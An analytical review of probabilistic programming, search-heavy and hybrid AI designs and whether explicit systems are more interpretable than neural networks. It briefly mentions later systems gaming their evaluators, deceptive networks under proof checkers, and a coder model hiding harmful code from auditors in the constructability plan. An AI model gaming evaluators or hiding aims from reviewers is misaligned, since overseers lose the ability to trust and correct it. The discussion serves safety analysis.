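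*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues at MIT, 2025) applied probabilistic programming to writing under strict constraints, such as a sentence with particular words in particular places. GPT-4o wrote a short inference program for each task, and many copies of a language model with only a billion weights carried it out by sequential Monte Carlo. If the program forced "Glasgow" into a sentence beginning "The year begins", the small model gave that word a very low probability, and the inference software dropped the attempt. On the more tightly constrained tasks, the small model did better than GPT-4o and came close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. A person can read the system's search procedure, but its knowledge of English is still in the model's weights.

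ProbComp's *Probabilistic Computation Project* (2026) describes a plan to scale up probabilistic programs as other companies have scaled up neural networks, and calls this an "alternative shot-on-goal for AGI". It reports that the project's tools need about 20 times fewer lines of code than expert handwritten versions, and that special hardware could make such programs 100 to 10,000 times more power-efficient. These figures apply to particular tools and workloads, and neither they nor the results above show a system with nearly the range of a leading language model.

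ProbComp also says that its programs, unlike neural networks, can report what they know and what they don't. They can do this only for sources of uncertainty that the program includes. In an example from Becker and colleagues, a program fits a curve to data, assuming that every measurement is equally reliable. When some measurements are badly wrong, it fits a poor curve with high confidence. Once the programmer adds the possibility of faulty measurements, the program can identify which measurements are probably faulty.

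### Russell's case for well-founded AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has based a plan for safe general-purpose AI on probabilistic programming. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, he calls the aim "well-founded" AI, meaning that people can rigorously understand how a system works, what knowledge and goals it has, and what it will do.

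In *Safe AI*, Russell says that an AI system's base should have an exact meaning and be divisible into components, like a probabilistic programming language. Developers should be able to derive the whole agent's behaviour from its components and how they fit together. For example, if only one component can place orders, and it can't exceed a spending limit, then the agent can't overspend, however its other components behave. The underlying software should be formally verified, which means having a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated property. Russell also wants a secure digital environment in which hardware runs only software that carries proof of its safety. The agent's goals would come from an assistance game, in which it starts uncertain about what people want.

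His example of a suitable program detects fake online accounts. A few lines of code encode the assumptions that most people are honest and have one account, that dishonest people typically have about 100, and that accounts with the same owner nearly always recommend each other if they do business. With 950 honest people and 50 dishonest ones, there would be about 5,950 accounts and nearly 18 million pairs, and the same lines cover every pair.

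This explains several of the reasons Russell (2022) gives in *If We Succeed* for his bet. Engineers can improve such a system by adding a fact instead of collecting more data, and they can analyse it in terms of the knowledge it contains. He argues that neural networks, which are circuits, are poor at expressing general knowledge of this kind. He adds that deep learning needs far more data than people do and often fails in unfamiliar conditions, and he thought this might prevent major projects such as self-driving cars from succeeding. He considers prior knowledge essential for learning reliably from a few examples.

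AI2050's *Stuart Russell* profile also argues that an AI would need to know physics to invent the observatory that detects gravitational waves, because it wouldn't have billions of such observatories to learn from. This is a good argument that inventors need knowledge, but a weaker one for keeping that knowledge in explicit code, since a language model also learns physics from textbooks.

The best practical evidence for probabilistic programs is the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty. Russell says it began as a program that took only a few minutes to write, and that in operation it may handle hundreds of thousands of uncertain quantities. There is much less evidence that the approach can produce a general-purpose agent. AI2050 lists five research papers from Russell's project, none of which presents such an agent. One concerns inference in probabilistic programs, and another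 looks for planning inside a chess-playing neural network.

In 2022 Russell thought it likely that within a decade the field would move back from pure deep learning to modular systems based on logic and probability, with neural networks handling perception. He acknowledged that many colleagues disagreed. So far, language models have instead become more central, even within probabilistic programming. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 also somewhat weakens his argument about learning from few examples.

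### Could one program model the whole world?

The fake-account program is short because the same few regularities apply to millions of cases. The main objection to scaling up this approach is that most knowledge of the world isn't so compact. Common sense poses the same problem for program synthesis. A critic commenting on the Alignment Forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* lists a few things that a general model would need to represent: that tyres are usually black, that some people frown on wearing white after Labor Day, and which inequality to try in a certain kind of mathematical problem. Programmers couldn't enter all of this by hand, so the system would have to form most of its own concepts. The critic expects it to have millions, billions or even trillions of learned parts, without names that a person would recognise.

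The critic accepts that a probabilistic program may need fewer parts than a neural network. People can read a program with five parts much more easily than a network with 5,000, but they can't read a program with a trillion parts, even if the equivalent network needs a quadrillion.

A researcher in probabilistic programming replies in the same discussion that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. Game engines, Pixar's image-rendering software and epidemic simulators are large, useful models of parts of the world, and people can work with them even if nobody understands every line. The designers of a learning system can also restrict it to programs with a sensible structure, and language models may be able to name the parts it invents. Russell similarly describes science as a modular body of knowledge that people learned from data. But people took many years to build these examples,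 and the researcher concedes that using program synthesis to build such models is still in its infancy.

A newer reply is that no single program has to cover everything. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a small probabilistic program for each question. Given a description of a canoe race, the language model lists the relevant factors, such as strength and effort, works out how they depend on each other and writes the code. Ordinary inference then produces the answer. In three experiments about sports, these answers matched people's judgements better than the same language model's answers alone, even when other participants had added unexpected details, such as injuries, to the descriptions.

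This keeps each program short enough to read and makes inference computationally feasible. However, the experiments measured agreement with people, not whether the answers were correct. The general knowledge also stays in the language model, which determines what each program includes. If it leaves out a rower's injury, Bayes' rule can't correct the omission, and the program may give a precise, confident forecast based on the wrong model of the race.

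## Search-heavy and hybrid systems

Search plays a part in both program synthesis and probabilistic inference. Search-heavy systems, such as chess engines, rely mainly on search, which starts more or less from scratch with each new problem.

### How tree search works

A tree search begins with the current situation and works through what could follow. In chess, the root of the tree is the position on the board. Each branch is a legal move, which leads to a new position with branches of its own. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.8 billion possible sequences of six moves. A program therefore has to choose which sequences to examine.

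AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, uses a neural network to help make this choice. In each round of its search, it follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, then expands that position by adding its legal moves to the tree. The network estimates how promising each move is and how good the position is, here on a scale from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program then backs this value up by updating the average for every move on the path. If a move averaged 0.50 over 19 visits and the new position is worth 0.90, the average becomes (19 × 0.50 + 0.90) / 20 = 0.52. For the opponent's moves on the path, the same position counts as 0.10.

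At each position s on the way down, the program picks the move a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the move's average value so far, so the first term favours moves that have scored well in the search. P is the probability the network gives the move before any search. N(s) is the total number of visits to moves from this position, and N(s, a) is the number of visits to this move. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as the move gets more visits. The constant c sets the weight of this bonus relative to Q. The table shows a position after 100 visits, with c = 1.

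| Move | Average value Q | First impression P | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.68 | 79 | 0.635 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.467 |

The program tries B next, although A has the better average. If three more visits leave B's average at 0.50, its score drops to 0.632 and the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has visited most.

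This selectiveness saves a lot of computation. AlphaZero won its matches against Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. But the search can correct the network's mistakes only in the positions it examines, and the network largely determines which positions those are. Suppose the network assigns a brilliant move an initial probability of 0.001, and the program scores moves as 0 until it has tried them. If a rival move scores 0.55, the search would need about 300,000 visits before it tried the brilliant one.

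### SAT solving

Logical search doesn't depend on such estimates. A SAT solver receives a set of variables, which work like on/off switches, and a list of rules such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". It looks for a combination of settings that obeys every rule, or proves that none exists. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software. If no rule mentions more than three switches, the problem is called 3-SAT. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 combinations, too many to try one by one.

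Modern solvers avoid most of that work through conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. Suppose that if switch 1 is on, switches 2 and 3 must be on too, but that 2 and 3 can't both be on. The solver tries turning switch 1 on, works out the consequences and finds a contradiction. It then adds the rule "switch 1 is off", which eliminates half of all the settings, however many other switches there are. Solvers can handle millions of variables this way on many practical problems, although some much smaller problems are too hard for them.

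The solver "learns" the new rule only by deducing it from the original rules, so the new rule can never exclude a correct answer. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, can steer the search away from the best move. All the solver's information about the problem comes from the rules that someone supplied. If those rules leave out a requirement, the solver may return a setting that breaks it.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

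Many other hard problems, including scheduling and route planning, can be translated into 3-SAT, so computer scientists have long wanted to know how fast 3-SAT can be solved. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The best earlier algorithms took about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.386n), which is consistent with the hypothesis.

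In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with a faster algorithm, and both results have machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's algorithm takes at most about 2^(C × n × log log n / √log n) steps, where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

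*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the method with a small example that has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, a computer can't count the solutions to each rule separately and multiply. The algorithm therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3, which makes the count 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts with three solutions and one solution, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm then uses that value and the slope of −2 to calculate the true count, 5, at T = 0. Larger puzzles give curves instead of lines and don't split so cleanly, and most of the proof is about limiting the computation they require.

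The result is asymptotic: it describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it may not help with any problem that a computer could store. Dias and Lima calculate that if C were 2, the general bound would beat trying every setting only above about 10^32 variables, and if C were 3, only above about 10^126. Even if C were 1, it would beat the older 1.307^n bound only above about 10^79 variables. For formulas with a limited number of rules per variable, they also traced the constants through the proof and found that the guaranteed running time beats trying every setting only when the number of variables and rules together has more than a billion binary digits.

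Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting when there are fewer than 2^131,071 variables and rules. Later versions may have better constants, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that none will ever beat CDCL in practice.

The theoretical consequences are also limited. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, remains open. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer hold, but their conclusions may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these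 conclusions follow, in slightly weaker form, from a hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis rules out, for example, solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99), where the exponent is about 871,000 for a million variables.

The refutation therefore doesn't make a search-heavy route to transformative AI noticeably more likely. Unguided search is still just as slow on real problems. Neural networks found both algorithms, so the episode is better evidence that they can help with search than that they are unnecessary for it.

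### Which part knows and which part decides

Hybrid systems combine learning and search in several ways, and arguments about their safety depend on where the knowledge is stored and which component makes the decisions. If the knowledge is in explicit code, people have some chance of reading it. If a simple, reliable component makes the final decision, a bad suggestion from a network may do little harm.

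| Pattern | Where the knowledge is | What makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A network guides a proof search and a checker verifies the result | Mostly in the weights | The network and search choose what to try; the checker accepts or rejects it |
| A language model proposes programs and an evaluator scores them | In the weights during the search, then partly in the finished program | The evaluator's scores determine which programs survive |
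| A language model writes a controller that runs without it | In the controller's code and any networks it calls | The controller's code |
| Networks interpret the input and a separate procedure reasons about it | Partly in an explicit store of facts and evidence | The reasoning procedure |
| Language models write an AI in plain code and people audit it | In the code, as far as possible | The code, once people have approved it |

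### Proof search with a checker

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, uses an AlphaZero-style search to prove theorems. Each move is a proof step in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A network proposes steps and estimates how promising an unfinished proof is, and Lean rejects any invalid step. DeepMind trained the network on about 80 million statements that a language model had translated into Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People translated the problems into Lean, and some proofs took up to three days.

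By late 2026, language models were proving much harder results with a looser form of this pattern. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, while producing 14 million tokens (word fragments). Anthropic describes no tree search, but Lean still verified the result.

As long as the proof checker works, an unreliable or even deceptive network can't get a false theorem accepted. This strong guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. But it covers only the statement someone wrote in Lean, which may differ from what they meant. It is also hard to extend beyond mathematics and software, because no checker can establish that a business plan or a medical treatment is a good idea.

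### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, replaces the checker with a score. It keeps a collection of programs and shows some of the better ones to a language model, which proposes changes to the code. An evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best ones join the collection. This is genetic programming with a language model in place of random alterations, so a much larger share of the changes make sense.

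AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

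Google can run that scheduling rule without the language model, and engineers can read and debug it, but they can still miss errors in a readable program. A high score from the evaluator is also weaker evidence than a proof checker's approval, because it shows only that the program did well on what the evaluator measured. Later systems have gamed their evaluators.

### Controllers that run without their author

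*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to write programs that control robot arms. Each candidate is a whole repository, a folder of program files that work together. A coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) tests a repository in a simulator, studies its failures and rewrites it. The new version goes forward if it earns more reward than its parent on a small batch of tasks. The system also keeps versions that are best at only one task, because a later improvement may build on them. At the end, the version with the highest average reward becomes the controller, and no language model writes or corrects its code while it runs.

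On seven simulated tasks with 100 trials each, RHO's controller succeeded 70.0% of the time. The best earlier system, CaP-Agent0, had reached 68.29%, but it called a language model up to 66 times per trial. CaP-Agent0's success rate fell to 24% when it had to write its code in one attempt. On a harder test with rearranged objects or altered instructions, RHO's controller scored 45.0%, compared with 18.17% for CaP-Agent0. A neural network called π0.5, which turns images and instructions directly into movements, scored 12.83%.

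The search took 200 rounds and cost $2,821, while a single session with the same agent cost $3.19 and produced a controller that succeeded 30% of the time. The evolved controller wiped up a spill in all 100 trials but completed a nut-assembly task in only one.

Much of what the search discovered is in readable code. For example, the controller rejects a grasp if the arm can't reach the required position, and tries a second way of detecting an object if the first is too uncertain. But the controller still relies on neural networks to find objects and suggest grasps, so an engineer who has read all the code doesn't know when those networks will fail. Elmaaroufi and colleagues tested everything in simulation and expect the controllers to need retuning for real robots.

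RHO also improved the instructions and tools of a language model that stays in charge of the robot, raising success on the harder tasks from 23.5% to 44.3%. The method and the readable repository are much the same in both cases, but here the language model still makes decisions as the robot works, so an audit of the code alone would miss much more.

### Separating knowledge from reasoning

A new London company, Metis Reasoning, wants to store more of a system's knowledge outside the neural network's weights. Its founder, Thore Graepel, helped create AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero. *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* (Butcher, 2026) describes a design in which neural networks would interpret language and images, while a separate record would hold what the system knows, what is uncertain and the evidence for each conclusion. People could inspect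 and edit this record, and restrict access to parts of it.

Graepel calls the design a generalisation of AlphaGo. The comparison fits the design's explicit search better than its explicit knowledge, because AlphaGo's knowledge of how to judge positions was in its neural networks. Metis says it has a prototype that can reason about PhD-level scientific problems, but it had published no independent benchmarks when it launched in October 2026.

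### Constructability

The most ambitious of these plans is "constructability", which Segerie and Gédéon proposed in 2024. Language models would write their own replacement in plain code, one reviewable change at a time. After a mistake, the models would propose a specific correction instead of adjusting millions of weights. Other models and people would review the correction, run tests and try it in simulation before adding it to the system. The result would be a collection of specialised programs, and reviewers could remove dangerous skills before anyone used them. Small neural networks would handle narrow tasks where plain code proved too hard to write.

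The main precedent is Stockfish before it adopted a neural network. Its chess rating rose from 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines, so a program can become far better than any person without becoming enormous. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, which makes it easy to test whether a change helps. Segerie and Gédéon imagine that a more general system might need something like 10 million concepts at 10 lines each, or 100 million lines of code. At 1,000 lines a day, one reviewer would need about 400 years to read it.

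They also built a small prototype to recognise a type of flower, mostly daisies. Separate small networks detected petals, discs, leaves and stems, and others combined the results. The prototype was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%, while an ordinary network of similar size reached 92%. They could replace the petal detector with another one without a noticeable loss of accuracy, which was one of the properties they wanted. But they had to sort the training images of flower parts by hand, because the AI models they tried were too unreliable.

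A more basic difficulty with the plan is that the best available coder is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands. Segerie and Gédéon would confine it to a laboratory and release only the code that passes the audit. Their plan requires an international agreement to keep all powerful neural systems confined, and they acknowledge that the world isn't moving toward one. They also assume that reviewers can ignore "deep deception", in which an AI hides its aims too well for ordinary checks to reveal them. If that assumption is wrong, the coder could hide something harmful in code that looks safe.

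Segerie and Gédéon think their argument that the plan is feasible is stronger than their argument that it is safe. They see the main uncertainty as whether general ability can be divided into separate, understandable parts. As a test, they suggest trying to write a Go program in plain code, or a suitably modular hybrid, that beats AlphaZero. RHO shows that coding agents can now write useful controllers, but it relies on networks for perception, so that question remains open.

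## Whether people could read such a system

Segerie and Gédéon want people to audit an AI's code before anyone uses it, and Russell wants developers to know what knowledge and goals their systems have. Both plans assume that people can read explicit knowledge. This in turn assumes that the system consists of explicit parts, that a person can understand each part separately, and that someone who understands the parts understands the whole.

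"Understand" can also mean several things, three of which Lipton (2016) separates in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A person might be able to work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time, each part of the model might have a plain meaning, or people might understand the learning procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single answer. A decision tree with a million branches could have a plain meaning at every branch ("blood pressure over 150") and still be too big for anyone to grasp. Lipton therefore denies that rules and decision trees are readable by nature, and thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. He argues from the limits of human attention and offers no experiments.

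### Which parts are explicit

Every AI system already has parts that people can read. Mayer, in *Goal*, proposes designing the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of training a network, so that people can reason about the result. Byrnes replied that people already write readable code for the learning algorithm and for the procedure that uses what the system has learned. In a language model, these are gradient descent and the forward pass through the network. People can't read the learned content, and Byrnes expects the same would be true of a system that stores its knowledge as a graph of probabilities.

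He told Mayer that an algorithm has to learn the facts about the world because programmers can't enter them all by hand. The result, he said, will be a huge collection of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". Mayer thought even this would be a lot of progress, because people don't understand the internal structures of neural networks. Mayer also hoped designers could require a learned model to have a tidy structure, much as programmers avoid "goto", an instruction that makes code hard to follow by letting it jump elsewhere.

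### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes that explicit parts are any easier to understand. His example in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* is a well-known causal diagram in which the season affects how likely it is to rain and whether the sprinkler runs. Rain or the sprinkler can wet the pavement, which makes it slippery. The first column lists the diagram's arrows, the second replaces the labels with random strings, and the third gives the same structure a different subject.

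| Labelled | Random strings | Another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Season → rain | qv7 → m2k | Season → room temperature |
| Season → sprinkler | qv7 → x9d | Season → exercise |
| Rain → wet pavement | m2k → t4w | Room temperature → sleep quality |
| Sprinkler → wet pavement | x9d → t4w | Exercise → sleep quality |
| Wet pavement → slippery | t4w → b8h | Sleep quality → productivity |

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain and, independently, a 40% chance that the sprinkler has run, and that either one always wets the pavement and nothing else does. The chance of a wet pavement is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. Given a wet pavement, the chance that it has rained is 0.30 / 0.58, or about 52%. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance of rain drops back to 30%, because the sprinkler would have wet the pavement anyway. A computer does the same calculation when rain, wet pavement and sprinkler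 are replaced by the random strings m2k, t4w and x9d. The chance of m2k given t4w is 52%, and it drops to 30% given x9d as well. The answers are just as correct, but a reader can no longer tell that they are about rain.

Wentworth concludes that the diagram looks readable largely because of its labels, which play no part in the mathematics. In his view, interpretability means connecting a system's internal parts to things in the world, and a label doesn't establish that connection. To find out whether a node labelled "tree" stands for trees, someone would have to check that it responds to bonsai, bare winter branches and children's drawings, but not to lamp posts. A researcher who suspects that a neuron detects trees has to do the same checks. Wentworth suggests that people may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled neuron means.

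When a system forms its own concepts, people have to name them afterwards. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, a program that built new concepts out of basic ideas in set theory. Lenat inspected the concepts as the program ran, and when he recognised one as the prime numbers, he renamed it. He could do this because he already knew what a prime number was and the program's definition was exact. A concept that a system learned from experience might be unfamiliar to people and have no exact definition.

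### Size, structure and a human vocabulary

Byrnes accepts Wentworth's main point but thinks the title is too strong, because having fewer unlabelled parts helps in a small system, though not in one with a trillion unlabelled parts. In his exchange with Mayer, he compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to one with 5 million lines of Python and a million nonsense variable names. He considered the code only slightly less inscrutable.

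That comparison may understate the advantage of explicit code. If an engineer could work out what each name meant in five minutes, a million names would take about 83,000 hours, and a team of 100 could finish in about five months. At the same rate, a trillion names would take the team more than 400,000 years. Explicit code could therefore be a large practical advantage in a moderate-sized system, even if it made no difference in one that covered the whole world. Five minutes is optimistic, though, since some names may stand for things that people have no word for.

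Other participants in the discussion of Wentworth's post thought that structure helps even without labels. One argued that discovering that a network was carrying out a known method of Bayesian inference on a large graph of probabilities would be a great advance in interpretability, even if nobody understood the graph, and that developers who build a system that way know this from the start. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it. He also agreed with a participant who said that a system can grow larger before it becomes unmanageable if people define a job for each piece than if training optimises everything together. That participant warned that this restriction might greatly reduce performance.

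A human-chosen vocabulary also lets readers tell what kind of thing a part represents, even when they don't know exactly what it is. The system that Lake and colleagues built for handwritten characters can only combine pen strokes, so every program it learns is about pen strokes, whatever its variables are called. Byrnes accepts this for handwriting but doubts that it would work for general knowledge. He asks how anyone would put English labels on the intuitions behind Edward Witten's mathematics or a speech by Martin Luther King.

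Mayer has a different objection to Wentworth, which is that networks can also use stranger methods than a programmer would. In clock arithmetic, 9 + 5 makes 2. A programmer would add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 12. A neural network that learned this kind of arithmetic used waves instead. In effect, it turned 9 o'clock into an angle of 270 degrees and 5 o'clock into 150, added them to get 420, and read off 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. Mayer points out that this method would be harder to follow than the ordinary one even if it were written in Python. Byrnes replied that the ordinary version has no unlabelled parts, and that an AGI with no unlabelled parts could not do anything useful in the real world.

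One commenter traced the disagreement to the word "learning". A neural network is also readable if someone chooses each neuron's meaning in advance and sets the weights to match. Logic and probability models have a reputation for being readable largely because people wrote most of the well-known ones. The large rule-based systems of the past are a favourable test of readability because their builders chose every part.

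### When one part depends on another

Even a correct label can mislead someone who looks at only one part of a system. Lipton mentions a model in which vaccination appears to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model includes age. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people are vaccinated, but only 200 of 1,000 young people. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 1% and 2%. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups. But 82 of the 1,000 vaccinated people fall ill, compared with 56 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A model without age would therefore contain a clearly labelled number that makes vaccination look harmful.

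MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, had the same difficulty with rules that people wrote by hand. It advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, and did well in several formal evaluations. At each question, the user could type "WHY" to see the rule that had prompted it. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) describes trying to teach medical students with these rules. The students could read every rule, but the rules didn't include the reasons behind them.

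For example, one of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. Users couldn't learn from the rule that the drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule if a child has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work. Doctors who followed the rule often couldn't explain it either.

Some conditions in MYCIN's rules weren't medical claims. For example, a rule might apply if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic, where the age condition only kept the program from asking whether children were alcoholics. The order of the conditions within a rule sometimes reflected an expert's strategy, but MYCIN tried the rules in numerical order. If a user wanted to know why one question came before another, the true answer was often that its rule had a lower number. The rules also didn't include the fact that *E.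 coli* is a bacterium.

Experts could also summarise the rules in ways that the system couldn't. One rule gave 18 numbers for how different levels of protein in the spinal fluid affected the likelihood of four kinds of meningitis. An expert summarised it by saying that a level below 40 suggests a virus, and a level above 100 suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. Clancey found that people other than those who wrote the rules struggled to change them.

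Clancey's remedy was to make more of the knowledge explicit by recording the reasons, the strategy and the relations between concepts. This would help, but he saw no natural limit to it, since every reason has further reasons. In a later memoir, he recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He came to think it contained only the builders' representations of what three doctors knew.

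### Larger rule bases

A rule base can also change too quickly for people to keep up with it. Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to configure its computers. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it grew to 6,200 rules in seven years, and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed well enough, but it was becoming harder to change, so the company designed a new rule language and began to rewrite the system in it. Its engineers could read any rule, but they had trouble knowing what else would change when they edited one.

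Lenat's later project, Cyc, is the largest test of hand-written knowledge. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes four decades and about 2,000 person-years of work, which produced tens of millions of statements in formal logic. For example, if staff read that someone led a horse into a barn while its head was wet, they would add the fact that horses have heads, then generalise it to animals. They checked every statement by hand, and software warned them when a new one seemed to contradict an old one.

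Cyc has an advantage in how it explains its answers. It often produces arguments of a hundred steps, and a user can see each step and the source of every fact in it. A person can read such an argument in an afternoon without reading the tens of millions of other statements in Cyc.

However, Lenat and Marcus stress that nearly all of Cyc's statements are true only by default. For example, people love their children, but there are exceptions. If an argument has 100 steps, each 99% reliable, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step holds is 37%. A reader could therefore reasonably accept each step even though the conclusion may well be wrong. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%, so small flaws that a reader would hardly notice matter a lot.

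Reading the statements isn't enough to predict what Cyc will conclude from them, either. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning could generate tens of billions of new conclusions. To find useful ones quickly, Cyc uses more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, with a general theorem prover as a last resort. The staff noticed that the theorem prover had run out of time on over a million queries in a row. When they looked further back, they found that this had been happening for decades, and they switched it off. Cyc is perhaps the most explicit AI system ever made, but its builders learned that one of its central parts was useless only by observing the system, much as they would have with a neural network.

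### Experiments with readable models

These cases come mostly from the people who built the systems, but psychologists and computer scientists have also run controlled tests. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prices, and others saw only the results. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, but both versions made the same predictions.

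People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. The participants weren't experts, and an engineer auditing code has more time and training. Even so, the result is a concern for any plan that relies on human review, because the main purpose of review is to catch mistakes.

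Readability can still help when the reader has relevant knowledge. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, but only because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first could have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor who read the rule "asthma lowers the risk" in the model would probably become suspicious at once.

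### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with labels, because every term has an exact definition. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day his computers had compiled every file and confirmed that the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on.

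The proof was therefore certain before anyone could survey it, meaning follow it from beginning to end and see why it works. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks established the theorem without explaining the proof, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. Alpöge wrote that a complete text would be routine to produce but would be "a huge, unreadable document".

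Every part of this proof is explicit, and a specialist could check any single step, yet the proof as a whole was still not understandable. This is strong evidence against the idea that understanding each part of a system is enough to understand the whole.

Alpöge had expected the proof to be massively simplified, and on 25 November a version of 76,000 lines appeared, more than 220 times shorter than the first. Rubinstein's checks confirmed this version too. A person reading 1,000 lines a day would need about 47 years for the first version and 11 weeks for the second. Most of the original length evidently came from how the proof was written rather than from what the mathematics required. The same may be true of some AI systems that look too large to read.

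Shortening the proof is only part of explaining it. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from several AI models, but the guide still depends on 13 hypotheses it doesn't prove. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

A model of the everyday world would be harder to compress safely than a mathematical proof. Lean can confirm that a short proof establishes the same theorem as a long one, but no program can confirm that a shorter account of human life has kept all the exceptions that matter. Developers might also prove some properties of a system without reading it, but only properties they can state exactly.

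### What people can read in a neural network

Researchers now do for neural networks much of what Wentworth thinks any learned system would need. They look for internal patterns that stand for something, name them and test whether the names fit. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million such patterns, called features, from a language model, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. The number of features is of the same order of magnitude as the number of statements in Cyc, but an algorithm found the features, while Cyc's staff spent decades writing the statements.

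A year later, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with the ones for California, it answered Sacramento. This result is better evidence than a programmer's label because it shows that the features have the effect their names suggest. However, the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a fraction of the computation. Most of what happens inside the leading models of 2026 is still unexplained.

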